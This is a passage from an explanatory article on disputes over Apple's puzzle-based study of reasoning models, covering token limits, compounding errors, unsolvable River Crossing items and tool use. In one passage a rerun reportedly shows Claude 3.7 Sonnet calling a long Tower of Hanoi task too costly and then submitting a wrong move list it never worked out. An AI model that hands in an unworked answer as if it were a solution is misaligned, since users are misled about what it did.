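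But the token limit can't explain the collapse itself. Most models failed before nine disks, as Lawsen acknowledges, and a list of moves for eight disks takes only 4% of the limit. Khan and colleagues point out that the trace can use another 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, which still leaves plenty of room.

Lawsen's revised explanation is that the models chose to stop early. Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, reran the Tower of Hanoi test for *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* and found some support for this. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then produced a wrong list of moves without working it out. This would explain why traces get shorter and why supplying the algorithm didn't help. Chan considers it good judgment to avoid thousands of tedious steps. That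 is a fair defence of a model that declines the task or offers a program instead, but a weaker defence of one that also submits a wrong answer.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the output-limit explanation by giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the Tower of Hanoi in stages, asking for a few moves at a time and starting each request from the position already reached. In ten trials per size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, trouble started at four disks because they often moved pieces back and forth without making progress. The length of a single reply therefore wasn't the only problem. The study included no standard model, so it can't show how much thinking helped with the shorter requests.

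### Small errors over many moves

Khan and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that small errors add up. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of completing $m$ moves is

$$P(\text{success}) = p^m$$

Even if a model got each move right 99.99% of the time, it would complete the 8,191 moves of a 13-disk Tower of Hanoi without error only 44% of the time. Accuracy can therefore fall steeply as disks are added without any sudden loss of ability.

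The same formula can produce most of the three-regime pattern. Suppose the standard model gets 99% of moves right and the thinking model 99.9%. In the table above, their success rates are close at three disks, 69 points apart at eight, and both near zero at 12. The gap grows and then vanishes even though each model's accuracy per move stays the same. But the formula doesn't explain why a standard model would be better on small puzzles.

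A constant error rate also doesn't fit all of Apple's data. The first mistake should then come at about the same point in any long list, whatever the number of disks. Yet models sometimes got past move 100 with eight disks and failed before move 50 with 15. Their behaviour changed in some way on the larger puzzles, and the change may plausibly be the one Chan observed, that Claude stopped working out the moves.

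The number of moves is also a poor measure of difficulty across different puzzles. Claude with thinking on solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time but failed an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Lawsen explains that each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require choosing among many possible moves. He adds that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, although the checker accepted any valid one. A model that followed the prompt would have attempted a much harder problem than the one it was scored on, and a thinking model might have spent many tokens doing so.

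### The impossible crossings

Lawsen's most serious criticism is that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution. The original study tested six or more pairs with a three-person boat, which can't get that many pairs across. Even a model that correctly replied that the puzzle was impossible would have scored zero.

These puzzles can't show any difference between thinking and standard models, because both are certain to fail. They also make the third regime look longer than it is, and could lower both kinds of model's average scores across puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues later removed River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. Lawsen estimated that 12 disks is the largest size whose list of moves fits within the limit.

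Some failures remain after the impossible puzzles are removed, since Claude had already failed with three pairs, which is solvable. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that examples with more than two pairs were rare on the web. Chan replied that solutions for three pairs are easy to find, including on Wikipedia, under the names "missionaries and cannibals" and "jealous husbands". Models seemed to do much better when he used those names instead of "actors and agents", so some of their success probably comes from memory. o1-preview also did worse on disguised Blocksworld problems, as described earlier, which suggests the same.

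When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easier than it sounds because a simple routine solves it. Two pairs cross together, then one pair brings the boat back and collects the next pair. Nobody is ever separated from their agent, and repeating the routine takes everyone across in 197 trips. There is no such routine for five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair result shows that a model can make more than a few correct moves in River Crossing, but it is weak evidence that models can search for difficult solutions.

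The NeurIPS version also softens some claims. In several places it now describes accuracy as collapsing to "near-zero" instead of zero, and it describes thinking models as operating "mostly" below their token limits. Neither change affects the comparison between thinking and standard models on medium puzzles.

### Code, tools and newer models

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. He reports that models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, but says he ran too few trials for firm statistics. The result shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry it out move by move, which is what Apple tested. A standard model might well recall such a familiar program too.

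For a claim about products, though, a test is fairer if it lets models run code, because customers can often do the same. Khan and colleagues tried this with River Crossing. Without tools, the thinking model o4-mini failed to solve the puzzle with five pairs and a three-person boat, and sometimes answered that it was "logically impossible". With a Python tool, both o4-mini and the standard model GPT-4o solved it, usually with a program that searched the possible positions.

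The number of positions explains why that works. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the same puzzle, gives the count before removing unsafe positions as

$$2^{2n+1}$$

because each of the $2n$ people, and the boat, can be on either bank. Five pairs have 2,048 positions, which a program can check almost instantly. Twenty pairs have about 2.2 trillion, so the solver needs a better idea. With 20 pairs and a boat for four, GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty rule and submitted its invalid result. o4-mini also started with a faulty rule, but its own simulation exposed the error, and it switched to keeping the pairs together.

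This comparison suggests that thinking can still help when both models have tools, because a model has to notice when its program is wrong. But it is a case study of two different models on one puzzle.

All these scores come from models released by mid-2025, so they aren't a guide to what current models can do. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more of Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks than the best classical planner did, so the 2025 collapse points are unlikely to have been permanent limits. But those tasks differ from Apple's, so the result can't show where accuracy would collapse on Apple's puzzles now. Thinking can still be turned off in Claude Opus 5, so running it on the solvable puzzles with thinking on and off, each with and without a code tool, would measure the effects of thinking and tools separately.
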